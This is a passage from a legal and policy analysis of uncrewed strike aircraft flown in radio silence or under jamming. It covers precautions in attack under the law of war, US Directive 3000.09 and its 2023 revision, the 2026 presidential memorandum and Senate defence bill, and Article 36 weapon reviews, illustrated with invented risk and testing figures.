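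The comparison with precision weapons only partly supports staying silent. A bomb can be used only once, but a transmitter still works after it has sent a picture. Sending the picture does give up some secrecy, because the enemy may learn that such aircraft are in the area and what their signals look like. That loss matters, though how much depends on the mission. The German manual also accepts that in some situations only precision weapons can satisfy the duty to protect civilians. By analogy, there may be places where an attack is lawful only if a person has looked at the target very recently, and a fully silent aircraft would be the wrong weapon to send there.

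Silence has less effect on the duty to warn. A warned crew would drive the launcher away, so circumstances would probably not permit a warning even with perfect communications. The duty to choose the target whose attack would endanger civilians least may matter more. If two launchers threaten the same city, one in a forest clearing and the other beside a road that refugees use, planners should send the silent jet to the one in the forest.

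### How quickly a human look goes out of date

Suppose that civilians arrive at the farm at random, on average 0.2 times an hour, or once every five hours. The figure is invented. If arrivals are independent of each other, the chance that nobody has come after $t$ hours is $e^{-0.2t}$, so the chance that the scene has changed since a person last looked is

$$1 - e^{-0.2t}$$

After five minutes this is about 1.7 percent, and after 90 minutes about 26 percent. In the launcher example, where the strike comes half an hour after the last look, it is 9.5 percent. The table also includes two other invented rates, one for a remote road at night and one for a road refugees are using.

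| Time since a person last looked | Remote road at night (0.02 arrivals an hour) | Farm by day (0.2 an hour) | Refugee road (1 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 minutes | 0.2% | 1.7% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 90 minutes | 3% | 26% | 78% |

The formula contains only the rate and the time, so a human decision goes out of date just as fast under jamming as under silence. But the reason for the lost contact may change the length of the gap, since a silent jet would probably lose contact earlier than a jammed one. The risk at the farm is about 15 times higher for the silent jet if its gap is 90 minutes and the jammed jet's is five.

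Planners can also reduce the rate at which people arrive. According to Human Rights Watch, cited by Quéguiner, US forces in Iraq in 2003 tried where possible to bomb urban areas at night, when people had left the streets. In the table, a 90-minute silent flight at night carries a lower risk than a 30-minute one by day. The ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and surroundings also lower the risk, since a smaller area receives fewer visitors and a shorter operation leaves them less time to arrive.

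The model is crude because refugees tend to arrive in groups, one bus makes another more likely, and the formula ignores that civilians may leave. Some arrivals also would not make the expected harm excessive. Software could lower the risk further. If the jet recognised newly arrived civilians nine times out of ten, the chance that they were present and the jet missed them would fall from 26 to 2.6 percent after 90 minutes. That only helps if somebody has tested the software on families in a bus beside a farm, at the angle and in the light the jet would encounter.

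Still, the calculation is a reasonable guide to what planners should ask before ordering silence. They know how long they plan to keep the jet out of contact, and they can learn something about the road.

### Cancelling an attack nobody can reach

The treaty's rule on cancelling attacks is oddly stricter than its other rules on precautions. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, with no mention of feasibility. The ICRC's version, based on its study of customary law, requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel. Read literally, the treaty's wording might seem to make any weapon that nobody can recall unlawful.

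Jensen points out that nobody can recall a shell from a field gun. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first person to throw a rock in anger. But a shell is in the air for a minute or so, and the scene at the farm has about a 0.3 percent chance of changing in that time. A jet that flies for an hour and a half leaves much more time for change. A cruise missile is a better comparison, but forces have mostly used cruise missiles against fixed targets, which planners can study for days.

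Even Jensen says that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack based on evidence from outside or evidence they gather themselves. He doesn't say whether either alone would be enough. Under listen-only silence, the jet can use both. Under full silence it has only its own sensors, and the same is true under jamming unless the force manages to get an order through. When the scout reports the bus, headquarters learns that the attack may be unlawful. A jammed force can still try to call the jet off at that point, which a fully silent force can't do.

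States disagree about how much this matters. According to Bruun and her colleagues, several read the duty to cancel as requiring a person to be involved at the time of the attack. On that reading, a mission planned in full silence would breach the duty unless the target and its surroundings left nothing for a person to judge. Other states reject this reading, and the ICRC does not go quite so far. It says that users must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time, but that a weapon which doesn't allow this must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself. In its proposal for a new treaty, the ICRC would allow this substitute only where supervision is not feasible, so a silent force would have to explain why it could not supervise the weapon.

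People have sometimes stopped an attack very late. At a briefing in April 1999, NATO described a pilot who had already released a weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into woods. Forces now call this "shift cold". Shifting cold requires somebody to see the danger and have a working link to the weapon. A jet keeping radio silence could do it only with software that recognised the danger.

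If a crew finds a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on a building it has orders to bomb, Quéguiner says it must suspend the attack, report what it has seen and ask for confirmation. If no confirmation comes, the attack stays suspended. A designer could give the jet the same instruction for any vehicle or person that the planners did not expect. Under radio silence, the jet could either transmit a request or go home. Under jamming, if the request failed, it could only go home. In both cases, the jet would not attack without an answer. Quéguiner also insists that instructions issued in advance can never be final, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that allows no new instructions after take-off.

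### How much the jet's own safety counts

Attackers may consider the danger to their own forces when they decide whether a precaution is feasible. Blank quotes an example from John Cherry and colleagues in which attacking a target that is safer for civilians is not feasible because it would put the attacking forces at much greater risk. The disagreement is about how much weight to give this danger, and the committee that reviewed the Kosovo bombing did not resolve it. If the attackers' safety always came first, almost any precaution would be optional, since looking more closely at a target nearly always exposes them to more danger. But a rule that gave their safety no weight would require pilots to fly into anti-aircraft fire just to identify a vehicle, and air forces would ignore it.

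With no pilot aboard, a force can cite only the value of the jet and its missions. That value does count. The American manual permits forces to save precision weapons for later engagements, and in another of the examples Blank quotes, a surveillance aircraft is unavailable to verify a target because commanders need it more urgently elsewhere. But a jet can be replaced, and forces build uncrewed aircraft partly because they can accept losing them. It would be strange if a force could use the same arguments to protect an uncrewed jet as it uses to protect a pilot.

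A force that uses uncrewed aircraft should also be expected to take more precautions. Blank explains that what is feasible depends partly on the technology an attacker has. If that excuses a force whose satellites have failed, it should also raise the standard for a force with better equipment. An aircraft that can fly low, wait over a road or send a picture without risking a pilot's life makes these precautions more practicable than they were for the pilots over Kosovo.

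Breaking silence may put more than the jet at risk. If the enemy detects its signal and shoots it down, the launcher survives and may fire on a city. The enemy may also learn the aircraft's route and find others on it, or the force may have to send a crewed bomber to finish the job. These risks can justify silence because they concern people, but they depend on the particular mission. A force that has one jet in the air and a second ready to take off cannot claim that a single loss would be decisive. Losing the mission also matters little if the picture would have shown that the attack had to stop anyway.

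Invented numbers can show why the size of the risk matters. Suppose a jet has been silent for 90 minutes when it reaches the farm, and sending one picture five minutes before the strike adds a 2 percent chance that the enemy shoots it down first. Over 100 such missions, the force would lose about two extra jets, and in about 25 missions the pictures would show that civilians had arrived since the last look. It would be very hard to argue that sending the picture was not feasible. If the picture added a 60 percent chance of losing the jet, most of the missions would fail, and a commander could reasonably say that sending it was not feasible.

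The commander would then have to choose between attacking silently and not attacking at all. Although the planners had no practicable way of reducing the 26 percent chance that civilians are beside the launcher, they know about it before take-off, so they have to include it in the harm they expect when they judge proportionality. That makes it very hard to justify attacking a launcher that will still be parked at the farm tomorrow.

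## What does US Directive 3000.09 require of a weapon that will be out of contact?

American commanders and weapon designers have to follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons with autonomous functions, as well as the law of war. Ashton Carter signed the first version as deputy defense secretary in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in the same post in January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

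The directive does not require operators to stay in contact with a weapon until it attacks. But senior officials have to approve most weapons that choose their own targets, and a weapon that cannot stay within the limits people have set must stop or get further instructions. The text mentions jamming but not radio silence, so how it applies to a silent aircraft mostly has to be inferred.

### The rule that disappeared in 2023

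The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels. If communications were "degraded or lost", such a weapon was not allowed to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

The rule applied whatever caused the loss of communications, so it covered a jammed link, a hill in the way or a broken antenna. It probably also covered a radio that a commander had ordered off, because operators would have been just as unable to reach the weapon, and the rule would have made little sense if a commander could avoid it by turning off a radio. A force might still have argued that it had suspended communications rather than lost them.

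The rule bound only semi-autonomous weapons, so a force that wanted a drone to pick its own targets after losing contact could propose it as an autonomous weapon and ask for senior approval. The rule prevented a remotely controlled drone from becoming autonomous without approval when its link failed.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the rule. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons. A drone built to choose new targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs senior review whether an enemy or a commander cut the link. For weapons deliberately designed this way, the new text therefore has much the same result as the old one.

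The two versions differ more over accidents. Suppose a drone locks onto an army truck, jamming cuts its link, and it drifts onto the ambulance behind the truck. Its designers would arguably have fallen short of the 2012 rule, which concerned what the weapon does without contact. The 2023 exemption depends on what its makers intend, so the drone would still count as semi-autonomous, and only the general duties to test weapons and limit failures would apply.

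Officials played down the revision. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core "remains unchanged". Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the department had made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. That is a fair description of the rules on approval, but the revision also removed a plain instruction to designers about what a drone should do when it is out of radio contact.

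### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

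Being out of contact does not by itself trigger this review, because a missile flying to a building that an operator chose is still semi-autonomous. A "fire and forget" missile that looks for its target near the end of its flight is also semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the chosen target will be the only one in view.

The jet in the launcher example does need approval, because its operators told it to strike any launcher it found. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target does not count as one. If the operators had restricted the jet to the launcher they saw, it would have remained semi-autonomous. But the jet could not have attacked that launcher after the launcher moved, unless it could reliably tell it from others of the same model.

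The directive exempts some defensive autonomous weapons from senior approval if they are "operator-supervised", meaning that operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Since 2023 this exemption has covered weapons that defend uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels against equipment such as incoming missiles. An uncrewed jet could therefore carry a gun that fires at approaching missiles by itself without that approval, as long as an operator could stop it.

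That condition is hard to reconcile with a mission flown in full silence, because nobody could stop the gun during the flight. Under listen-only silence, operators could send the order to stop, but they would need another source to tell them that the gun was firing at the wrong thing. The ability to stop a weapon that reacts within seconds is of little use to operators who cannot see what it is doing.

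Jamming is a less obvious problem because the designers provided a way to intervene and the enemy has blocked it. The Department of Defense definition refers to what a weapon is "designed" to allow, so the gun would probably keep its status. A commander's order to go silent is different, because regional commanders ("combatant commanders" in the directive) must not use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. A commander who orders full silence could turn an exempt weapon into one that needs the approval of three senior officials. This reading is an inference, but it follows closely from the directive's wording.

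### Stopping the attack or asking for instructions

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, has to keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

The department tightened this duty in 2023. The 2012 version mentioned only a time limit, and it required the weapon to "seek" human input, while the current one requires it to "obtain" that input. Read literally, the 2012 wording might have let a jammed drone send a request, get no reply and carry on, but the current wording requires a reply first.

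Suppose the planners told the jet to attack before 14:45 and within five kilometres of the farm, and the launcher drives out of that circle. If the enemy is jamming the link, the jet cannot get an answer and has to let the launcher go. If the jet is under orders to stay silent, it can let the launcher go or transmit a request, if somebody is listening and can reply. Whether it is jammed or under orders to stay silent, the jet may not follow the launcher on its own authority.

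This duty gives the families on the bus less protection, because the bus arrives at the farm within the planned time and area. The "other relevant" constraints would protect them only if the planners had set one that covered the bus, such as a rule that no other vehicle may be within 200 metres, and if the jet's software could detect the breach. One could also argue that an attack beside the bus always falls outside the commander's intentions, since no American commander intends to kill refugees. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't help unless the software recognises the people in the bus.

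Under both radio silence and jamming, the duty is only as effective as the limits people write before contact ends. The 2012 version required testing and training that would "ensure" compliance, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" in it. The newer wording more accurately reflects what testing can prove, and it also gives officials more room to accept a weapon that sometimes makes mistakes.

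### Jamming as a failure and silence as a plan

The directive defines a failure as a weapon losing its intended functions or being unable to perform as designed. Its list of possible causes includes jamming, communications degradation, decoys and human error. The original 2012 list, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, already included communications degradation.

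Chosen radio silence fits this definition badly, because a jet that stops transmitting when ordered is working as designed and has not lost any intended function. The definition's list is open-ended, though, and one could describe silence as communications degradation that a force inflicts on itself.

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and testers to try weapons against an enemy who uses realistic countermeasures. A US programme therefore has to find out what its jet does when an enemy jams it. The directive has no equivalent requirement to test the jet on a 90-minute flight with its transmitter switched off, although this longer gap in contact may be more dangerous than jamming.

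Silence still matters indirectly because it makes the consequences of other failures worse, and designers have to take those consequences into account. If the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, an operator in contact may be able to stop the attack, but nobody can stop a fully silent jet. An enemy who listens for transmissions is arguably also using a countermeasure. A realistic test would include such an enemy and might show how much danger a short transmission adds.

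The directive's definition of minimising failures gives some support for letting a weapon attack while out of contact. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets". So the directive does not require a weapon to turn back whenever contact ends, even if jamming ended it.

Other provisions are written as if operators will have some contact with the weapon. Its controls must give them "transparent feedback" on its status and clear procedures for switching functions off. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. The wording does not require continuous feedback, and a jet keeping radio silence could perhaps satisfy the principle by shutting down its own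 weapons. That safeguard would be weak if the unintended behaviour came from the same software that had to detect it.

### When a force changes how it uses an approved weapon

Officials approve a weapon for particular uses. If a modified version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures, it needs a new review before development and another before it enters service.

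New enemy jammers come under "expected adversarial countermeasures", but a decision to fly the weapon in radio silence has no obvious place on the list. The department might approve the jet for missions with a live link, and also allow it to attack alone if jamming breaks the link in the last five minutes. If the air force then wanted to fly it in radio silence for an hour and a half, it could argue that no new review is necessary, because the software is the same and officials have already accepted that the jet may attack without contact.

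That argument leaves out how much the mission has changed. Using the invented figures for the farm, civilians are about 15 times more likely to have arrived unseen after 90 minutes than after five. Nobody will be watching for most of the flight, and the jet will encounter many more situations on its own. Planned silence is better seen as a new kind of mission that needs a new review. The Department of Defense text does not settle this, because it does not define a substantial difference. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only if one of the armed services or another part of the department asks.

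The directive also requires combatant commanders to use such weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. Ordering silence for a jet that testers have flown only with a live link would be difficult to reconcile with that requirement. The order may come from much lower in the chain of command, since the commander on the spot sets the level of emissions control and the staff may treat an uncrewed jet's transmitter like any other. If the approval specified how long the jet may stay silent and whether it must keep listening, that commander could check the order against it.

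These rules work only if the department knows how forces are using their weapons. The armed services must monitor them for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were building AI tools and weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said that their project's requirements did not follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show how the department treats weapons already in the field. But it suggests that a gradual shift towards longer silent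 flights could go unnoticed.

### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", senior officials may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the approval requirements. The 2012 version of the directive required the two under secretaries then involved and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to make the request. Since 2023 any one of the three under secretaries now involved, or the vice chairman, has been able to make it.

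This need is not the same as military necessity in the law of war. The waiver lifts the requirement for senior approvals and for the checks that the approving officials must make, but the law still applies in full. The duties to design weapons for appropriate human judgment and to stop or obtain instructions also remain. The 2012 waiver expressly kept the legal review. The current waiver has no such exception, but a separate paragraph that it doesn't cover still requires the armed services to do the review.

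Jamming is a more natural reason than chosen silence to request a waiver of the ordinary review. An enemy might introduce a new jammer in the middle of a war and ground a whole fleet of remotely controlled drones within days, as has happened to units in Ukraine. A force usually decides on silence well in advance, so it normally has time for the review. But if an enemy suddenly deployed receivers that made every transmission fatal, the need to fly silently would be as urgent as the need to resist jamming. The directive does not exclude a need that the force created itself, so the deputy secretary would have to decide how much that matters.

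### Two readings of "appropriate" judgment

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase.

US officials have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and setting. A gun that protects a ship from missiles has seconds to react, while a jet looking for launchers may have an hour. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, compares the American standard with similar wording from Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and in NATO's principles ("appropriate levels of judgment and care").

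Parts of the directive support the view that people can exercise this judgment before launch. The approving officials must check that the weapon's "planning and employment processes" make such judgment possible. The directive also accepts weapons that attack without further input once someone has activated them. On this reading, the planners of a silent flight exercise judgment when they choose the area, the time limit, the type of target and the conditions for turning back. Horowitz's remarks to reporters, which Breaking Defense published in 2023, also support this reading, because he stressed that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

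Critics object that a standard this flexible may not exclude anything. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the phrase as lacking a clear definition. If any decision before take-off can count as appropriate judgment, the directive allows five hours of silence as well as five minutes and gives commanders no limit. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* questions whether the directive's categories are precise enough for different kinds of target groups and new uses of AI, and recommends tighter definitions rather than a new policy.

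The defenders are right that the text allows judgment before launch, and requiring a person to approve each strike would outlaw defensive weapons that the Pentagon has long accepted. But whether that judgment is "appropriate" must depend on what the planners could know. A decision about an empty stretch of ocean stays sound for longer than one about a farm beside a busy road. If so, the word limits planned silence more tightly than a brief loss of contact from jamming, because the planners of a silent flight can see before launch that their judgment will be out of date by the time of the attack.

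### An update that is overdue

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, until 3 September to issue an update and required a review every year after that. No new text seems to have been made public by early December 2026, so outsiders still have only the 2023 version to apply.

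The memorandum could make it both easier and harder to deploy an aircraft that will be out of contact. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which could mean fewer senior reviews. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a fully silent jet in flight. Operators can correct a listen-only jet, but they cannot monitor it through its own sensors.

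The department could interpret the definition loosely. The memorandum requires systems that are *designed* to be controllable, and a jet with a working radio arguably meets that test even when a commander has ordered it not to use the radio. Another passage requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. It deals mainly with contracts and suppliers, but the department could cite it in favour of weapons that need no radio link, since an enemy can degrade any weapon that needs one.

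In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote that the order "could also herald a major change" in US policy on autonomous warfare. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, want the update to cover more than individual weapons. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software at headquarters that directs a whole force.

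The proposal to bring targeting software within the directive would make it much harder to miss an autonomous decision made before a silent mission. Suppose the software picks a launcher from satellite images and loads its position into a jet, which flies there in silence and bombs it. If no operator selected that target, the decision was autonomous, but anyone who looks only at the jet will see a weapon attacking a preselected target, much like a cruise missile. A careful reviewer should notice the problem even under the current directive, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to select the target.

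### What the Senate's bill would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put rules on autonomous weapons into law, where the department could not change them by itself. It added them to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), sets defence policy and authorises most defence spending.

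The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Arms Control Today, weapons must let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack. They must also include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, send controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The draft would write the existing senior review into law and set up a repository for failures and near misses, but it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

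The table shows how four of these requirements would apply to an aircraft out of contact. The entries are inferences, because the draft does not discuss radio silence in these terms.

| Requirement | Jamming | Listen-only silence | Full silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision by operators | Possible until the jamming starts, and afterwards if part of the link survives | Possible if scouts or satellites are watching the target | Not possible during the flight |
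| A way to intervene or end the attack | Exists, but the order may not arrive | The jet receives the order unless an enemy also jams it | Only during planned listening windows |
| Fail-safe for manual control | The jet can leave the jammed area and wait for orders | Operators can order it to transmit and then take over | The jet can end its silence on a condition set before launch |
| Adequate monitoring data | Until the jamming blocks the downlink | A single picture or short status report at agreed times | None until the jet breaks its silence |

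A jammed jet would have little trouble complying with these rules, since its designers gave operators every means of control and the enemy took some away. A listen-only jet could probably comply too if it sent a short burst of data before attacking, though the department would have to decide whether one picture is "adequate". In or out of contact, a jet can easily record its target selection and hand over the record after landing, but a drone that explodes on its target would have to transmit the record beforehand or lose it.

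A jet that stays fully silent until it strikes would have the most difficulty complying. Its makers could say that the design allows supervision and that the commander chose not to use it. The draft seems to anticipate this, since it requires that weapons be both "designed and employed" in a way that preserves ultimate human responsibility. The department could answer that responsibility is not the same as control, and that a commander who signs the order remains responsible however long the jet is silent. To prevent fully silent attacks, Congress would have to prohibit them more plainly.

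The committee based most of this language on a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Coons's office, presented the bill as a framework for adopting AI rapidly while putting safety first. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that it would require human oversight and a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". If the final law contained such a threshold, a force could eventually fly fully silent missions with software that had passed it, and the cause of the silence would matter less than the test results.

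The draft makes the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee approved its bill in June 2026 by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House version would separately require updates to the policy on autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the committee, told reporters he expected Congress to settle it together with the dispute over defence funding,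 according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and the new Congress would have to start again. Reed is in line to chair the committee (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), so he would be well placed to bring the same rules back.

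## How should a weapon review treat a mode that is silent by design?

Whatever Congress decides, military lawyers already check new American weapons against the law of war before the armed forces acquire them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires most other countries to do the same. A jet designed to search and attack without transmitting would have to pass such a check. The main guidance on these reviews covers weapons in general, so any account of how a reviewer should treat radio silence is inferred from broader rules.

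### What Article 36 obliges states to decide

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires it to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Poison is unlawful in all circumstances, but most weapons are unlawful only in some, so a review often ends in approval with limits.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol (Buchan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The United States and Israel have not, but both review their weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand 2006), the ICRC's guide for governments, argues that the duty applies to every state, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which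 ones are illegal. The American practice is older than the Protocol. In the First World War, the US Army's lawyers judged a new armour-piercing bullet lawful, although pilots hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

The United States has not joined the treaty, and this matters more when a force uses a weapon in a new way than when the weapon itself is new. Article 36 covers new methods of warfare, and radio silence is a way of using an aircraft. American policy does not require review of new methods as such, though lawyers often examine one when the armed forces propose it for a new weapon.

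### How lawyers carry out a review

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes a small team of military lawyers who work outside the chains of command of the army, navy and air force. They review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing it, when it commits to buying it, and when the finished equipment enters service. The procurement team must hand over its documents, including live-firing results and computer modelling, and it checks that the lawyer has understood the technology. A second lawyer then signs the advice. If troops need something urgently, the lawyers can give advice orally and write it up later.

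The British lawyers review weapons, data links and the software that processes target data. A new tactical radio may not need a review, but an armed jet's link to its operators clearly does, because it carries the picture they see and their approval to attack.

Each US armed service has its own procedure for reviewing weapons. According to *U.S. Department of Defense Response to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute* (2017), the navy command that wants a weapon writes its lawyers a memorandum that lists the weapon's parts, explains what it does, compares its accuracy with that of similar weapons, and includes test data and a description of "exactly how the system will be used". The lawyer then asks whether the weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule prohibits it.

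The launcher-hunting jet would probably pass all three tests. It carries ordinary bombs, and a force could use it lawfully over an empty stretch of ocean. Silence would therefore come up only in the description of how the force plans to use the jet. The US Department of Defense says its lawyers check such a plan against the targeting rules if they receive a specific one. If the memorandum mentions only flights with a working link, the lawyer may never consider the silent ones.

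The navy and air force rules also treated aircraft as launch platforms and covered only the weapons on board. That makes sense for a crewed bomber, but if a jet's own software picks the target, a review of the bomb alone would miss the newer part, the software. Directive 3000.09 closes most of this gap because it requires a legal review of autonomous weapon systems in addition to the senior policy review. The air force was revising its rules in 2017, so the details may have changed.

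Lawand explains that reviewers may approve or reject a weapon, require changes to it, or restrict its use through the rules of engagement or standard operating procedures. British lawyers can record limitations, and Sweden's review body can press for a different design. An American reviewing lawyer can normally only recommend measures, such as training or a new rule of engagement, so a limit on silent flight would bind American crews only if somebody with command authority adopted it.

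### Is silence part of normal use?

Lawand quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which limits reviewers' duty to considering a weapon's "normal or expected use", since people can misuse almost any weapon. She says that use includes whatever the force's doctrine, tactics and operating procedures lay down.

Emissions control is a standing procedure that staff decide on before take-off, and a jet with a silent mode will fly silently whenever the plan calls for it. A reviewer should therefore examine a silent attack as a normal attack, from the last contact to the explosion. Testing the jet only with a live link would not be enough, because a weapon that passes when used one way may fail when used another.

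Unlike radio silence, jamming is not the force's choice, so a reviewer might at first class it with dust or extreme cold, as an adverse condition that the weapon must withstand. The reviewer would then check that the jet behaves safely when its link breaks. In a paper on weapons with automated and autonomous features, the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2015) wrote that reviewers must evaluate the risks of "unintended loss of control". That phrase describes jamming well, but planners who order silence intend the loss.

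Buchan's account of the law offers an objection to reviewing silence at all. He limits a "method" of warfare to the structural way a force uses a weapon and excludes the particular tactics and procedures of troops in the field. A commander's order to stop transmitting for one night would probably be a tactic. But Buchan counts high-altitude bombing as a method, and a silent mode that engineers build into a jet for regular use is at least as structural as a choice of altitude. The objection also matters little when the jet is new, because the reviewer has to consider its expected use anyway. It matters more when an air force starts to fly an old, approved jet in silence.

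A better objection is that heavy jamming is now as expected as silence, since armed forces buy autonomous drones largely to overcome jamming. The commentary's wording excuses reviewers from considering misuse, but that does not cover jamming, because a crew whose link the enemy jams is not misusing the weapon.

Some invented numbers show how far this objection goes. Suppose the jet's software attacks the wrong thing in 2 percent of attacks when no operator can step in, and in 0.2 percent when one can. In silent mode the rate is always 2 percent. If jamming breaks the link in 30 percent of the other missions, their average rate is

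$$0.3 \times 2\% + 0.7 \times 0.2\% = 0.74\%$$

and if jamming breaks it in 95 percent of them, the average is 1.9 percent, almost the same as in silence. The average is also the wrong figure for a reviewer to rely on. Article 36 asks about "some" circumstances, and an attack without contact is one of them, however often it happens. A reviewer who would refuse to approve a 2 percent error rate in silence should not approve it under jamming because the link usually works.

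Silence and jamming both need a full review of what the jet does when nobody can reach it, so checking only that the jet fails safely is not enough for jamming. The two modes differ more in what a reviewer can control. The force decides when silence begins, how long it lasts and whether the receiver stays on, so a reviewer can limit each of these. The enemy decides when jamming begins, so the reviewer can only limit where the jet may go and what it may do after the link breaks.

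### Two files for the same jet

Suppose the air force seeks two approvals for the jet in the launcher example. The first covers attacks in which the jet stops transmitting half an hour before it reaches the farm. The second covers attacks that operators expect to watch until the end, but in which the jet may go on searching if jamming breaks the link. The table lists what each file should contain, applying the general factors in Lawand's guide, such as accuracy, reliability, the area a weapon covers and whether its effects can be limited in time and space.

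| | Silent by design | Jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no operator | Trials of the whole search and attack after the longest silence the force wants | The same trials, with the link breaking at different points in the flight |
| Behaviour when the scene changes | People and vehicles arrive after the last contact; testers record whether the jet holds fire, goes home or sends a picture | The same arrivals; testers also record what the jet does when its request for instructions gets no reply |
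| Response to a recall order | Listen-only: share of orders the jet receives and obeys, with and without jamming. Full silence: orders sent in the listening windows only | Share of orders that get through as the jamming grows stronger, including jamming that the receiver does not notice |
| Limit on area | A set radius around the last known position, away from towns and busy roads | The same, tested with satellite navigation jammed as well |
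| Limit on time | A maximum silence written into the mission plan | A clock on board that starts when the link breaks |
| Limit on target type | Missile launchers only | Missile launchers only, or just the launcher the operators last saw |

The error rate takes the most testing to establish. If a jet makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 1 percent. After three flawless attempts, the most any company could have made in Ukraine's September 2026 test, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 63 percent. Simulation can supply more trials cheaply, but someone has to show that the jet's sensors respond to simulated buses and farmyards as they would to real ones.

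Even 300 flights could give testers little evidence of how well the jet detects a newly arrived bus. At the farm's invented rate of 0.2 arrivals an hour, fewer than 30 flights would include a new arrival in the half hour after the last contact. Testers therefore have to stage arrivals. If the jet detects all 29 of 29 staged arrivals, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten, but only if the staged scenes resemble real ones, including families as well as empty buses, in both good and bad light.

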